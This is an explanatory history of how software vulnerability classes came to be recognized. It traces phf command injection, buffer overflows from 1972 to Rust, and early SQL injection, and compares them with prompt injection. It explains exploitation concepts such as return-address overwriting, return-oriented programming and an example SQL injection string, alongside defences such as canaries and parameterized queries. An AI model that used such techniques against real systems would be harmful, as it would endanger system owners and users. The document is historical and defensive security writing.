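# How new classes of software vulnerability are recognized, from buffer overflows to AI agents

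## Vulnerability classes and how to date their recognition

A vulnerability class is a group of software security flaws that share the same basic mistake and that people find and fix in similar ways. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting are well-known examples. A recent one is prompt injection, in which a language model follows instructions in text that its developer gave it only to process. A class is usually recognized in steps. Somebody describes the mistake and a name catches on. Published attack methods, detection tools, catalogue entries, built-in protections and rules may take months or decades to appear. Dating these steps allows a comparison between old and new classes, but the comparison is often unsound because the dates mean different things for each.

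### From one bug to a class

In the mid-1990s, two popular web servers came with example programs, including a phone book called phf. To look up a person, phf built a command line from what a visitor entered in a form and passed it to the server's operating system. The programmers knew that some characters have a special meaning on a command line, so they filtered the visitor's input to disarm them. CERT Coordination Center's *phf CGI Script fails to guard against newline characters* (2001) explains that the filter missed the newline character. Anyone on the internet could include a newline in their input to add their own commands, and the server would run them.

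Jennifer Myers described the flaw in phf on BugTraq, a public mailing list about security bugs, on 5 February 1996. Her post is the first public discussion of it known to the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps coordinate the response to such flaws. Attackers exploited the flaw widely in 1996 and 1997. The repair added the missing character to the list of bad characters, which fixed phf but not other programs that assembled commands in the same way. The centre's broader advice addressed this kind of mistake in any product: let through only the characters that a program can certainly handle, instead of listing bad ones.

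MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the catalogue, now lists the mistake as *CWE-78*, "OS command injection". The entry covers any program that builds an operating-system command from outside input without neutralizing the parts that could change the command's meaning. The examples in CVE Find's *CWE-78 Detail*, a copy of MITRE's list, include flaws in three products that otherwise have very little in common: phf, a Wi-Fi router (2020 identifier), and a platform for handling language models (2024 identifier).

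A *vulnerability* is a specific flaw in a specific product that lets someone violate its security policy, meaning the written or assumed rules about who may do what. A *weakness* is the underlying kind of mistake, which produces vulnerabilities in many products. Christey and Harris (2009), in *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory*, illustrate the difference with an instruction that copies text without checking its length. The unchecked copy is a weakness, and it causes a vulnerability if an attacker can supply text longer than the space the program has set aside. An *attack* is an attempt to violate the policy, whether or not it succeeds.

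One vulnerability can involve two weaknesses and so belong to more than one class. For example, a program may miscalculate a length, reserve too little memory as a result, and then overflow it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) treat an overflow caused only by such a miscalculation as a single vulnerability, and advise asking whether a supplier could fix two faults independently before counting them separately.

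Four abbreviations recur in any account of the subject:

- CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public list that gives each known vulnerability an identifier.
- CWE, Common Weakness Enumeration, is the public catalogue of kinds of weakness.
- NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, adds severity, product and weakness data to CVE records.
- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, expresses severity as a number from 0 to 10.

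The phf record, which GCVE (1999) displays with all four side by side, shows how the work is divided. The CVE entry, CVE-1999-0067, has a one-sentence description, three references and "n/a" in the weakness field. NVD supplied the weakness label (CWE-78), the affected web servers and the maximum CVSS score of 10.0.

NVD no longer does this for every record. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, said it had been unable to clear a backlog dating from early 2024 and would move the backlogged records from before March 2026 to a category named "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* attributes the change to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* reports that since 15 April 2026 the agency has prioritized flaws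 that attackers are known to exploit, that affect federal systems, or that are in software the government has designated as critical. Counting NVD's weakness labels to measure the size of a class will therefore tend to undercount its recent members.

The word "class" can be confusing because CWE uses it in a technical sense. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* arranges weaknesses in four levels of generality, from "pillar" through "class" and "base" down to "variant". OS command injection, SQL injection and cross-site scripting are all bases, though most security writers call them classes. Terminology was already loose in 1999, when Mann and Christey complained in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, the paper that proposed the CVE list, that even "vulnerability" could mean anything from buffer overflows in general to one fault in one version of one program. They observed that a zoologist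 knows not to expect an entry for "bear" in a list of species, while a reader of a list of vulnerabilities had no idea what level of detail to expect.

### Data that ends up in control

The input to phf was supposed to be something to look up, but part of it controlled what the server did. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the same problem in the American telephone network of the 1960s. The network carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could get free calls with a toy whistle from a cereal box that happened to produce the right tone. AT&T could change some of the tones or try to keep them secret, but the trick stopped working for good only after a redesign, standard by the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel.

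Four of the most important classes of software vulnerability share this pattern. In a buffer overflow, input too long for its allotted memory spills into the memory next to it, where it can replace values that control the program. In SQL injection, text from a web form becomes part of a database command written in the language SQL. In cross-site scripting, text that one person submits to a website reaches another visitor's browser, which runs it as code. In prompt injection, a language model follows an instruction in an email or web page as though the user or developer had given it.

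These classes do resemble one another, but only loosely. MITRE's *CWE-74*, the catalogue's general entry for injection, separates overflows from the rest because an overflow needs some further fault before the attacker's code will run, while an injection needs only a component that parses the data. The entry's examples include both phf and a prompt injection flaw in an AI service. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against likening prompt injection to older injection flaws, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data for a fix to enforce. CWE also covers classes that don't involve mistaking data for instructions, such as insufficient randomness and badly set permissions.

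### Seven milestones

A recognition milestone is a step in a class's history that has a date, or at least a year. Seven of them are general enough to look for in any class:

1. First public description. Someone publishes an account of the mistake.
2. Settled name. Most people who write about the mistake use the same term for it.
3. Public recipe or mass exploitation. Instructions appear that let strangers repeat the attack, or attackers use it on a large scale.
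4. First tool. A program exists that finds the weakness or blocks attacks on it.
5. Catalogue entry. CWE, or a comparable public list, gives the weakness a place of its own.
6. Fix on by default. Compilers, frameworks or browsers protect programmers who have not asked for protection.
7. Standard or binding rule. A standards body, a regulator or a large customer tells developers to deal with the weakness.

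The recognition lag of a milestone is the time that separates it from the first public description:

recognition lag = date of the milestone − date of first public description

A class therefore has up to six lags, each measured from its first description, so "how long did recognition take?" has no single answer. A class can be named within days and still have no fix enabled by default for decades.

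The milestones are numbered only for reference and need not occur in that order. Attackers may exploit a flaw on a large scale before anyone has agreed on a name for it or even described it in public, in which case the lag is negative. Remedies can come early too. For command injection, MITRE recommends system calls that take a program's arguments as separate items, so that none of them can turn into a new command. Unix offered such calls well before the web existed, but phf used a more convenient call that takes the whole command as one string, and nothing in the system discouraged this. Because a fix may have existed all along, the sixth milestone requires one that is on by default.

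The names of vulnerability classes are hard to date. CWE's general entry for injection was first called "Injection", and MITRE renamed it in 2008, 2009 and 2010. The current title is thirteen words long and ends with "Injection" in brackets. According to a note in MITRE's entry for the more specific term "OS command injection", some people use it only when an attacker slips an extra command into one that the program was already going to run, while others use it for any attack that ends with the attacker's commands running. A term can be in common use long before people agree on its meaning, and usually only the date when it came into common use can be found.

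### Three problems with the measurement

The starting date is the weakest part of the calculation. Even for phf, a single, famous bug, the sources support different starting dates. The source code that the CERT Coordination Center reproduces contains a programmer's comment, "oops", dated 22 February 1994, directly above one of the calls to the filter. Somebody had apparently noticed a missing check and added it two years before Myers wrote to BugTraq. NVD dates its record to 20 March 1996, and the CVE entry is dated 29 September 1999. The lag from first description to CVE entry is about three years and eight months counting from Myers's message, and more than five and a half years counting from the programmer's comment.

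Dating the recognition of a whole class is harder than dating that of a single vulnerability. An engineer may remark in one paragraph of a long report that a particular input makes a system misbehave. Years later, someone else explains that the same mistake occurs in many systems, why it occurs and what an attacker could do with it. The remark has the better claim to be first, but only the general account could have changed what other programmers did. Where both exist, a careful chronology includes both dates and marks the one it counts from.

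The choice of starting date affects comparisons between classes more than comparisons within one class. Moving a class's starting date changes all its lags by the same amount, so the gap between its first tool and its default fix stays the same. But if historians have searched the 1970s thoroughly for one class and barely at all for another, the first will look slower for that reason alone. Every starting date is also only the earliest one known, so an older document could still turn up and lengthen the lags.

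Another problem is that the catalogues are young. MITRE's *History* records that CVE began in 1999 and that CWE was first released in 2006, so a class first described in 1972 could not have had a CWE entry for at least 34 years. The general injection entry's submission date, 19 July 2006, reflects when the catalogue's compilers took over material from an existing list, not when programmers understood injection. CWE did not cover hardware until 2020, so hardware classes could not have entries before then.

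One correction is to measure the lag from the class's first description or the opening of the catalogue, whichever came later. For old classes this gives a lag close to zero, which is fair to the cataloguers but shows only that the class was already familiar when the catalogue opened. Catalogue lags are worth comparing among classes that appeared after 2006. For older classes, the name, the first tool and the default fix are better evidence of when they were recognized.

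The last problem is that a history of recognition can include only the classes that someone eventually recognized. If a type of mistake never got a name, reports of it are scattered under other headings. Christey and Harris, who worked on the CWE catalogue, warned in 2009 that researchers could miss an innovation by diagnosing it as a common issue. Vague labels such as "input validation" make that easy, since almost any flaw that involves hostile input fits under them. The missing classes are by definition slow to be recognized, so an average over the named classes makes recognition look faster than it is.

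Recent classes also make recognition look faster than it is. By December 2026, a class first described in 2022 has had less than five years to reach any milestone, so all its measured lags will be short, and the milestones it has not reached have no lag to measure. Comparing its completed milestones with the full history of buffer overflows would make the newer class look quick even if its hardest milestones were still decades away. A fair comparison uses only the milestones that buffer overflows had reached at the same age.

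## Buffer overflows from 1972 to the present

A 1972 report to the US Air Force contains the earliest known description of a buffer overflow attack, in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory. A worm used an overflow to spread across the internet in 1988, and in 1996 a hacker magazine printed instructions that any competent C programmer could follow. Widely used compilers and operating systems began to protect programs by default only in 2003, and overflows still turn up in new products.

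### How an overflow takes over a program

A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for data of a certain size, such as a line of typed text. The programming language C, in which most operating systems are written, does not check that the data fits. If a program copies in too much, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

The memory just past the end of a buffer often holds important data. When a program calls a function (a piece of code that does one job), the processor stores the location where it should resume afterwards. This location, the *return address*, goes on the *stack*, an area of memory that holds the temporary data of the functions now running, including their buffers. On most common processors, the stack grows towards lower addresses while text fills a buffer towards higher ones, so text that runs past the end of a buffer can overwrite the return address.

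The 1996 article, by Aleph One, in *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, demonstrates this on an Intel computer running Linux. A function with a 16-byte buffer copies in a string of 255 letters without checking its length. The letters land as follows:

| Bytes of the string | Where they land |
|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | The buffer |
| 17 to 20 | A saved pointer to the calling function's variables |
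| 21 to 24 | The return address |
| 25 onwards | The function's argument and the caller's data |

Every letter is a capital A, which the computer stores as hexadecimal 41, so the return address becomes 41414141. When the function finishes, the processor tries to fetch its next instruction from that meaningless address, and the program crashes.

An attacker sends something more useful than the letter A:

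1. The input contains machine instructions, usually a few that start a shell, the program that accepts typed commands.
2. The input is long enough to reach the return address and replaces it with the address of those instructions.
3. The function finishes, and the processor jumps to the attacker's instructions and carries them out.

The new shell has all the privileges of the program that the attacker tricked. Many network services ran as "root", the Unix account with no restrictions, so a stranger who could send them text could take over the whole machine. The attacker doesn't need to know the addresses exactly. Cowan, Pu and colleagues describe two common shortcuts in *StackGuard*. The attacker can repeat the new return address several times, so that one copy lands in the right place, and can put a long run of do-nothing instructions before the attack code, so that a jump to anywhere in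 the run ends up at the code.

In a later set of slides, *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective*, Cowan blames old design decisions for this. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte instead of recording its length, and ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory. Both decisions were very hard to change by the time people wanted to change them.

### The 1972 report

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the available systems could not keep out a malicious user who was allowed to write programs. An appendix explained how such a user would break in. One operating system had a function that moved data between a user's memory and the system's own. It did not properly check the addresses the user supplied, so the user could overwrite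 part of the operating system, insert new code and "seize control of the machine".

Historians of the subject usually cite this passage, although the missing check was on the data's destination rather than its size. A passage three pages later is closer to a buffer overflow. It describes an attack on a Honeywell computer whose operators let ordinary users program only in restricted versions of BASIC and Fortran. One known way to break out of Fortran was to read data from a file into an array and keep going past the array's end. The operators had already removed the features this required, so the attackers filled an array with machine instructions and used a badly checked jump statement to run them.

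By October 1972, both parts of the later attack had been described: writing past the end of an array, and running instructions disguised as data. Neither passage combines them into an overflow that replaces a return address. October 1972 is a reasonable starting date for the class, but the descriptions are only a few sentences in a long report. A programmer who read them would not have learned how to attack a typical program or why C programs were especially exposed.

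Other early evidence consists of recollections. In a message to the BugTraq mailing list, Cowan (1997) quotes the security researcher Steve Bellovin, who remembered an overflow in the login program of the fifth or sixth edition of Unix. The program stored its record of whether a user had logged in right next to a buffer for typed input.

### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT/CC

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert T. Morris, a graduate student, began copying itself from computer to computer. One of its targets was fingerd, a service that answered questions about a machine's users. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explains that fingerd read each question with gets, a standard C routine that copies a line of input into a buffer but cannot check the buffer's size. The worm sent 536 bytes to a buffer that held 512, a size given in van Wyk's *report on the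 Internet Worm*, which circulated online in November 1988.

The two accounts differ on what the extra bytes did. Van Wyk thought they replaced the name of a command that fingerd was about to run. Spafford says they changed the return address to point back into the buffer, where the worm had placed instructions for starting a shell. He lists those instructions one by one, so his version is probably right. If so, the worm was an early public example of the complete attack.

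The overflow worked only on VAX computers. On Sun machines the same input only crashed fingerd, though Spafford estimated that a working version for them would have taken a few hours to write. The worm also spread by exploiting a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail and by guessing passwords. Some sites reported that it guessed more than half of their passwords. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, estimated that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers. In testimony about the report, GAO said that the internet then connected more than 60,000 computers, so the worm may have reached about a tenth of them.

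The government's response was quick. Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) dates the decision to set up a response team to a chance meeting on 14 November between an official of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the head of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on 6 December, with its coordination centre, CERT/CC, at the institute. (A copy of the announcement that carries the date 13 December seems to be a later posting.)

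Programmers patched fingerd within days, and audits soon found similar flaws in other Unix programs, but nobody fixed the underlying problem. Spafford pointed out that gets was one of a family of C routines with the same defect. He noted that experienced programmers knew this and used the routines anyway, and that the forthcoming American standard for C would include them. He expected new flaws to appear as memories of the worm faded.

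### The 1996 article

CERT/CC collected vulnerability reports and passed them to vendors, who could take years to release a patch. *Memory Errors*, a history of the field by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, describes how frustration with these delays led Scott Chasin to start BugTraq in November 1993 as a place to discuss flaws in public. In 1995 Thomas Lopatic published a step-by-step attack on an overflow in a popular web server, and soon afterwards Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, wrote a private note on the general technique.

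Aleph One's article followed in issue 49 of the magazine Phrack. Cowan's slides date it to August 1996, but Phrack's *Introduction* (1996), the index to the issue, is dated 8 November 1996. Aleph One, whose real name is Elias Levy, assumed only a basic knowledge of assembly language. The article explains the stack, works out the distance from a buffer to the return address, and builds the code that starts a shell one instruction at a time. Readers could try all of it at home on a cheap PC.

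It also shows that the name had settled by then. Anderson had no special term for the flaw and Spafford wrote of "overrunning" a buffer, but Aleph One used "buffer overflow" as an established expression. (MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, which opened a decade later, has several entries for the different kinds.)

Cowan recalls that attacks became rampant after the article appeared. By January 1998, Cowan and colleagues could refer to hundreds of reported exploits, and they thought "cook-book" descriptions such as Aleph One's had made new ones quite easy to construct. But Aleph One begins the article by reporting a large increase in overflows found and exploited over the previous few months. The article can't have caused that earlier increase, although Lopatic's and Zatko's work might have.

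### Why it took 24 years

Just over 24 years separate Anderson's report from Aleph One's article. Shostack, in *Buffer Overflows and History*, blames secrecy, arguing that insiders understood the attack by 1972 but did not discuss it openly, so nobody felt much pressure to build defences. After Aleph One explained it publicly, developers added protections to compilers and operating systems, and within about ten years stack overflows were becoming hard to find. Shostack suggests that if the article had come out in 1985, most of those defences would have been ready before the internet took off.

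The secrecy explanation is wrong if taken literally. Anderson's report is marked on its cover as approved for public release, and MITRE's *Computer Security Bibliography* (1980) lists it first among published works on the subject. After the worm, Spafford's explanation of the fingerd attack, including the machine instructions, appeared in the monthly magazine of the main American society for computer scientists.

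The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the flaw was public but practical knowledge of how to exploit it was not. Spafford left almost all source code out of his longer technical report on the worm because of worries about the "immune system" of computers on the internet, according to the report's abstract, reproduced in Unangst's *The Internet Worm Program* (2018). Zatko's note was private. Even in 1998, Cowan and colleagues had trouble finding attacks to test their defence against, because CERT and similar organizations were reluctant to release them. Knowledge was certainly uneven. In a mailing-list discussion on the worm's 18th anniversary, one participant concluded that even security specialists had not known overflows well before 1988, and Blue Boar (2006) answered by pointing to Anderson's report.

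A commenter on Shostack's post makes a similar distinction. Programmers had long known that writing past an array could crash a program or corrupt its data, and Fortran compilers for students checked for it in the 1970s. But programmers had not seen how easily an outsider could use this ordinary bug to take full control of a computer. If the commenter is right, the important delay was in understanding how serious the flaw was, and a technical warning in a government report could do little to shorten that delay.

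Kalat's explanation in *Nervous System* gives more weight to circumstances than to secrecy. In 1972 an attacker had much easier ways to break into a computer. An overflow required detailed knowledge of the target, and it was worth the trouble only if many similar machines shared a network. The risk grew as organizations settled on a few popular systems and hackers began trading information about their inner workings.

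The worm is some evidence for this. Morris had the skill, but his overflow attack worked on only one type of computer, and guessing passwords was also very effective. Aleph One wrote for Linux on Intel processors, a combination that was spreading quickly and that hobbyists could afford.

Kalat's explanation works well for the first 16 years and less well for the next eight. After the worm of November 1988, nobody could call the threat remote, yet no general defence appeared until 1997. Speed is part of the reason. According to Cowan's slides, a compiler that checked every use of an array could slow programs down by a factor of 3 to 30. But according to the same slides, an intern wrote the prototype of StackGuard, the first well-known compiler defence, in a few days, with fewer than 100 lines of changes to the GCC compiler. GCC had been available since 1987, so someone could probably have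 built a similar tool soon after the worm. It seems that nobody with the ability to do so thought it was urgent.

A monthly count of overflow exploits from about 1993 to 1998, sorted by type of computer, could help separate the explanations. If a lack of recipes was holding attacks back, attacks should jump soon after each recipe came out, first on the system it covered, and the new attacks should borrow its code. If networks and standard hardware mattered more, attacks should rise with the number of similar machines online, whether or not a recipe existed for them. Old bug reports from computer makers would also be useful. Evidence that engineers recognized overflows as security holes and left them alone would count against the secrecy explanation, while evidence that they filed them as harmless crashes would support its narrower form.

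On present evidence, a mixture of explanations is most plausible. Few attackers had a reason to use overflows before the late 1980s, and after the worm, a shortage of clear, practical demonstrations let vendors keep treating each overflow as an isolated bug. It is also unclear whether earlier publication would have been worth the costs. Another commenter told Shostack that costs seemed many times higher after the article than before it. The commenter who had stressed how easily an outsider could take control also doubted that anyone could tell whether the article or the wave of attacks after it prompted the defences. Shostack replied that the internet was smaller in 1985 and would have been cheaper to fix then, which is reasonable but impossible to test.

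### StackGuard and the canary

Programs for finding overflows existed before 1997. A debugging tool called Purify could check every memory access, but it made programs two to five times slower, so developers used it for testing and then switched it off. The new tools of 1997 had a small enough effect on speed that developers could leave them running, and they were designed to stop attacks.

Cowan (1997) announced *StackGuard* on BugTraq on 18 December 1997, and Cowan and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in January 1998. (The history by van der Veen and colleagues gives a release date of 29 January 1999, which must be a mistake if it refers to the first version.) StackGuard alters the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, to add two steps to every function. When the function starts, it places a number called a *canary* between its buffers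 and the return address, and it checks that number before finishing. An overflow that reaches the return address must first overwrite the canary, so if the canary has changed, the program records the attack and stops.

The canary is named after the birds that miners used to detect gas. In the prototype, the canary was always the same number, so an attacker could include it in the input. Later versions chose the canary at random each time a program started, or built it from characters that make C's copying routines stop.

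Cowan and colleagues tested StackGuard on eight vulnerable programs for which they could find working attacks. All eight attacks succeeded without protection, seven of them giving the attacker a root shell, and all eight failed when the canary was added. Two of the vulnerabilities became public after StackGuard was written, which was good evidence that it could stop attacks its designers had never seen.

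The result was weaker than it looks. The canary had stopped the attacks on Perl and SuperProbe only by accident, because it shifted the layout of memory. Neither attack touched the return address, and once the researchers adjusted them, both produced a root shell again. MemGuard, a stricter variant that locks the return address while a function is running, stopped the SuperProbe attack but not the Perl one. Eight cases are also too few to support the paper's statement that StackGuard "virtually eliminates" buffer overflow vulnerabilities. The morning after StackGuard was announced, Newsham (1997) objected on BugTraq that it protected only the return address. Cowan agreed, and claimed only that it stopped most of the attacks posted to BugTraq in the previous year.

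The overhead depends on how often a program calls functions. In tests with tiny functions that did almost nothing, the canary made each call take 69% to 125% longer, but a real program spends most of its time on other work. GCC compiled with StackGuard took 7% longer on a typical job, while a smaller program that indexes source code took 42% longer on a large set of files and 80% longer on a small one. MemGuard was far slower, and even the faster of its two versions more than tripled the time for the GCC job.

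Attackers found ways around canaries. In 1999 someone using the name Emsi worked out how to alter a value the canary did not cover, the saved pointer next to the return address. IBM researchers in Japan addressed the broader problem with ProPolice, which kept the canary and rearranged each function's variables so that an overflowing buffer could not reach the more sensitive ones.

### Non-executable memory and random addresses

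Another approach lets the overflow happen but prevents the processor from running the attacker's instructions. In 1997 Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a change to Linux that marked the stack as data only, so any attempt to run code there crashed the program.

Within months Peslyak also published a way to defeat it. Every C program has access to a library of standard functions, including one that runs a command. An attacker can point the return address at that function and leave a suitable command for it on the stack, so no new code is necessary. Van der Veen and colleagues trace how this reuse of existing code developed. In 2005 Sebastian Krahmer showed that attackers could use short fragments of functions instead of whole ones. *Return-oriented programming* took this further by chaining many fragments, each ending in a return instruction that leads to the next, into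 whatever program the attacker wants.

To reuse code, an attacker has to know where it is. The PaX project, which had extended Peslyak's protection from the stack to all of a program's data, introduced *address space layout randomization* for Linux in July 2001. This technique placed libraries, and in later versions the stack and the program itself, at different addresses each time the program ran. Attackers responded by looking for a second flaw that leaked an address. Many systems shifted each library as a single block, so one leaked address from a library was often enough to locate everything else in that library.

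Cowan's slides explain that randomization and non-executable memory are much stronger together. If only the addresses are random, an attacker can put a very long run of do-nothing instructions before the attack code, and a jump to a guessed address will probably land somewhere in that run. If memory is non-executable but addresses are fixed, the library functions are always in the same place, so an attacker can reuse them. With both defenses, the attacker must reuse existing code and find it first.

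All these defences existed as working software for years before ordinary users had them. The table lists the first working version of each defence separately from early cases where a widely used product had it switched on.

| Defence | First working version | Early defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | Peslyak's Linux patch, 1997 | OpenBSD 3.3, May 2003; Windows XP Service Pack 2, August 2004 |
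| Canary | StackGuard, December 1997 | OpenBSD 3.3, May 2003; Microsoft's C compiler, 2003 |
| Random addresses | PaX, July 2001 | OpenBSD, 2003; Windows Vista, January 2007 |

Some of these defaults gave only partial protection. In a longer version of their history, Van der Veen and colleagues note that OpenBSD 3.3 could not fully separate writable from executable memory on Intel's standard PC processors. Windows XP at first applied its protection mainly to Microsoft's own system programs. The same history dates Service Pack 2 to August 2005 in one passage and, correctly, to 2004 in another.

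The first fix to be on by default came more than 30 years after 1972, but only about five and a half years after StackGuard. Cowan notes with some regret that Microsoft, which reportedly developed its canary independently, brought the technique into mainstream use several years before the Linux world did. GCC 4.1, released in 2006, included ProPolice as an option that a developer or Linux distributor had to turn on. Ubuntu and several relatives of BSD Unix made it standard.

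In 1999 a tool called StackShield began saving a second copy of each return address in a safer place and comparing the two. Intel built a similar mechanism, the shadow stack, into processors launched in 2020. The shadow stack blocks most return-oriented programming but not attacks that corrupt other kinds of data. All these measures make an overflow harder to exploit but leave the bug in the program. Cowan predicted in his slides that overflows would keep happening until programmers gave up languages like C.

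### Standards and memory-safe languages

The gets routine, which the Morris worm exploited in fingerd, remained in C for 22 years after Spafford's warning. The American standard for C included it in December 1989, as Spafford had expected, and the international standard kept it in 1990 and 1999. The standards committee declared it obsolescent in a 2007 correction and removed it in C11, published in December 2011. The removal was easy to justify because no programmer can use gets safely on untrusted input. Other routines that do not check sizes, such as strcpy, are still in the standard because careful programmers can use them correctly and a vast amount of existing code depends on them.

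Government policy has since shifted its focus from dangerous routines to the programming language itself. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust, Java, Go and Python prevent a program from writing outside a buffer, either by rejecting the code before it runs or by checking it as it runs. The US National Security Agency recommended in November 2022 that organizations switch to such languages where possible. In December 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, urged software makers to publish plans for switching. The White House's cyber director made the same case in February 2024. Later that year CISA and the FBI said that makers of existing products in unsafe languages should publish a plan by 1 January 2026.

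CISA and the FBI published an alert about buffer overflows on 12 February 2025. The agencies called the defects "unforgivable" because the means of preventing them are well known, and cited recent examples in products from Microsoft, Ivanti, VMware and Citrix. The alert recommends memory-safe languages for new code and compiler protections for old code, including canaries, a technique from 1997. It is not binding on private companies. Overflows have dropped down the yearly rankings of reported vulnerabilities since the early 2000s, partly because website flaws became so numerous, but attackers still value overflows for the control they give.

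The best evidence that changing programming languages reduces memory-safety bugs comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. These bugs include overflows and related errors such as using memory after releasing it. Google's security team reported that they made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In November 2025 it reported that the share for that year had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall in those years just because other kinds of bug increased.

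Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old C and C++ code. Instead, it wrote more and more of its new code in Rust and other safe languages. Memory-safety bugs are concentrated in recently written code, so their number fell as the older code aged and developers found its flaws. Google also made other security improvements in those years, so the change of language may not explain the whole decline. The team estimated that Android's Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. That estimate rests on a single Rust vulnerability, which Google caught before release. It was a buffer overflow in a part of an image library that used Rust's "unsafe" mode, which permits operations the compiler cannot check.

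## SQL injection and cross-site scripting from 1998 to the present

Buffer overflows were the most frequently reported class of vulnerability each year until 2005, when SQL injection and cross-site scripting overtook them. Phrack, the magazine that had printed Aleph One's guide to overflows, published the earliest known description of SQL injection on 25 December 1998, along with a fix that still works. Microsoft engineers chose the name "cross-site scripting" in January 2000 for a problem that had affected web forums for several years. Within a few years, both classes had settled names, published attack methods and entries in vulnerability catalogues. Protections that don't rely on programmers' attention took longer to develop and are still incomplete.

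### A query built from strings

Suppose a website lets visitors look up phone numbers by name. The program behind it joins three pieces of text: the start of a database query, the name the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types Smith, the result is:

```
SELECT number FROM phones WHERE name = 'Smith'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. Now suppose the visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead. The program joins the pieces as before and gets:

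```
SELECT number FROM phones WHERE name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. The query now selects every row in which the name is x or the letter a equals itself. The second condition is always true, so the visitor gets the whole phone book.

A *parameterized query* keeps the name out of the command. The program sends the database a query with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's input separately:

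```
SELECT number FROM phones WHERE name = ?
```

With a parameterized query, the database parses the command, including its table, its condition and the place for a value, before it uses the input. It then searches for a person whose name is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds no match. The quotation mark cannot end the name early because the command has already been parsed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about web security, considers this complete protection when applied correctly, unlike the partial defences available against prompt injection.

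Parameters can stand for values but not for the names of tables or columns, so a page that lets visitors choose a column to sort by needs another safeguard, such as a fixed list of permitted choices.

### The Phrack article and the vendors' replies

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, a 1998 Phrack article by rain.forest.puppy (the pseudonym of Jeff Forristal), is mostly about flaws in Microsoft's web software other than SQL injection. The part on databases begins with the fact that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run several commands sent together. A visitor to a website could therefore add a new command to the programmer's, followed by two hyphens, which made the server ignore the rest of the original.

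Web pages that used Microsoft's IDC files had a partial defence. IDC doubled each single quotation mark in the input, which tells the database to treat it as an ordinary character. But numbers in a query have no quotation marks around them, so a visitor could type a phone number, a space and then a second command. Pages written in ASP, a more flexible Microsoft system, did not double quotation marks.

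Forristal suggested doubling the quotation marks in a visitor's input and checking that values meant to be numbers were numbers. He said it was best to keep raw SQL out of web applications by storing the commands on the database server and passing the input to them as parameters. ODBC, the standard way for Windows programs to reach a database, had already supported parameters since the early 1990s, and Java's equivalent had done so since 1997.

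The article's publication is a good starting date for the class, though the article is not a general account of it. Forristal tested only SQL Server 6.5 and asked readers whether Oracle and Informix databases had the same problem. He also left out working attacks, since he wanted only to show that the problem existed.

A colleague of Forristal's had already told Microsoft. By Forristal's account, the only one available, the company replied that this was not a problem and that nobody needed to do anything about it. Allaire, which made the web programming system ColdFusion, took a more careful position six weeks later. Its *Multiple SQL Statements in Dynamic Queries* (1999) showed how a visitor could delete a table of customers by changing a web address. Allaire denied that this was a security issue in ColdFusion itself and said that developers and database administrators were responsible for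 preventing it.

As Allaire said, the mistake was in its customers' code, so no single company could fix it. Compiler makers could protect thousands of C programs against overflows by adding a canary, without asking the programmers to change anything. But a database could not distinguish a programmer's text from a visitor's once they were combined in a query, so every developer had to learn about the problem separately.

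The threat also looked small. Forristal told Kerner (2013), in *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*, that few websites in the late 1990s used a full SQL Server database and that many ran on Microsoft Access, a simpler product. Access was no safer. Astley and Rain Forest Puppy (1999), in *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, found that the Access database engine evaluated any expression between two vertical bars, even inside quoted text. Microsoft had documented the vertical bar as a feature, but an attacker could use it to run commands on the server.

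### How SQL injection got its name

In that advisory of May 1999, Astley and Forristal called the problem described in Phrack the "MS SQL appension 'feature'". The researcher David Litchfield was still calling it "SQL insertion" in a talk he proposed in September 2000 and gave that October. The day before the talk, Chip Andrews published a "SQL Injection FAQ". Litchfield's conference slides, *SQL Injection and Data Mining through Inference* (2005), date the FAQ to 23 October 2000, 22 months after the Phrack article. In *Data-mining with SQL Injection and Inference* (2005), Litchfield said he believed the FAQ was the first public document to use the term "SQL injection", though the training organization SANS was using it in a weekly bulletin at about the same time.

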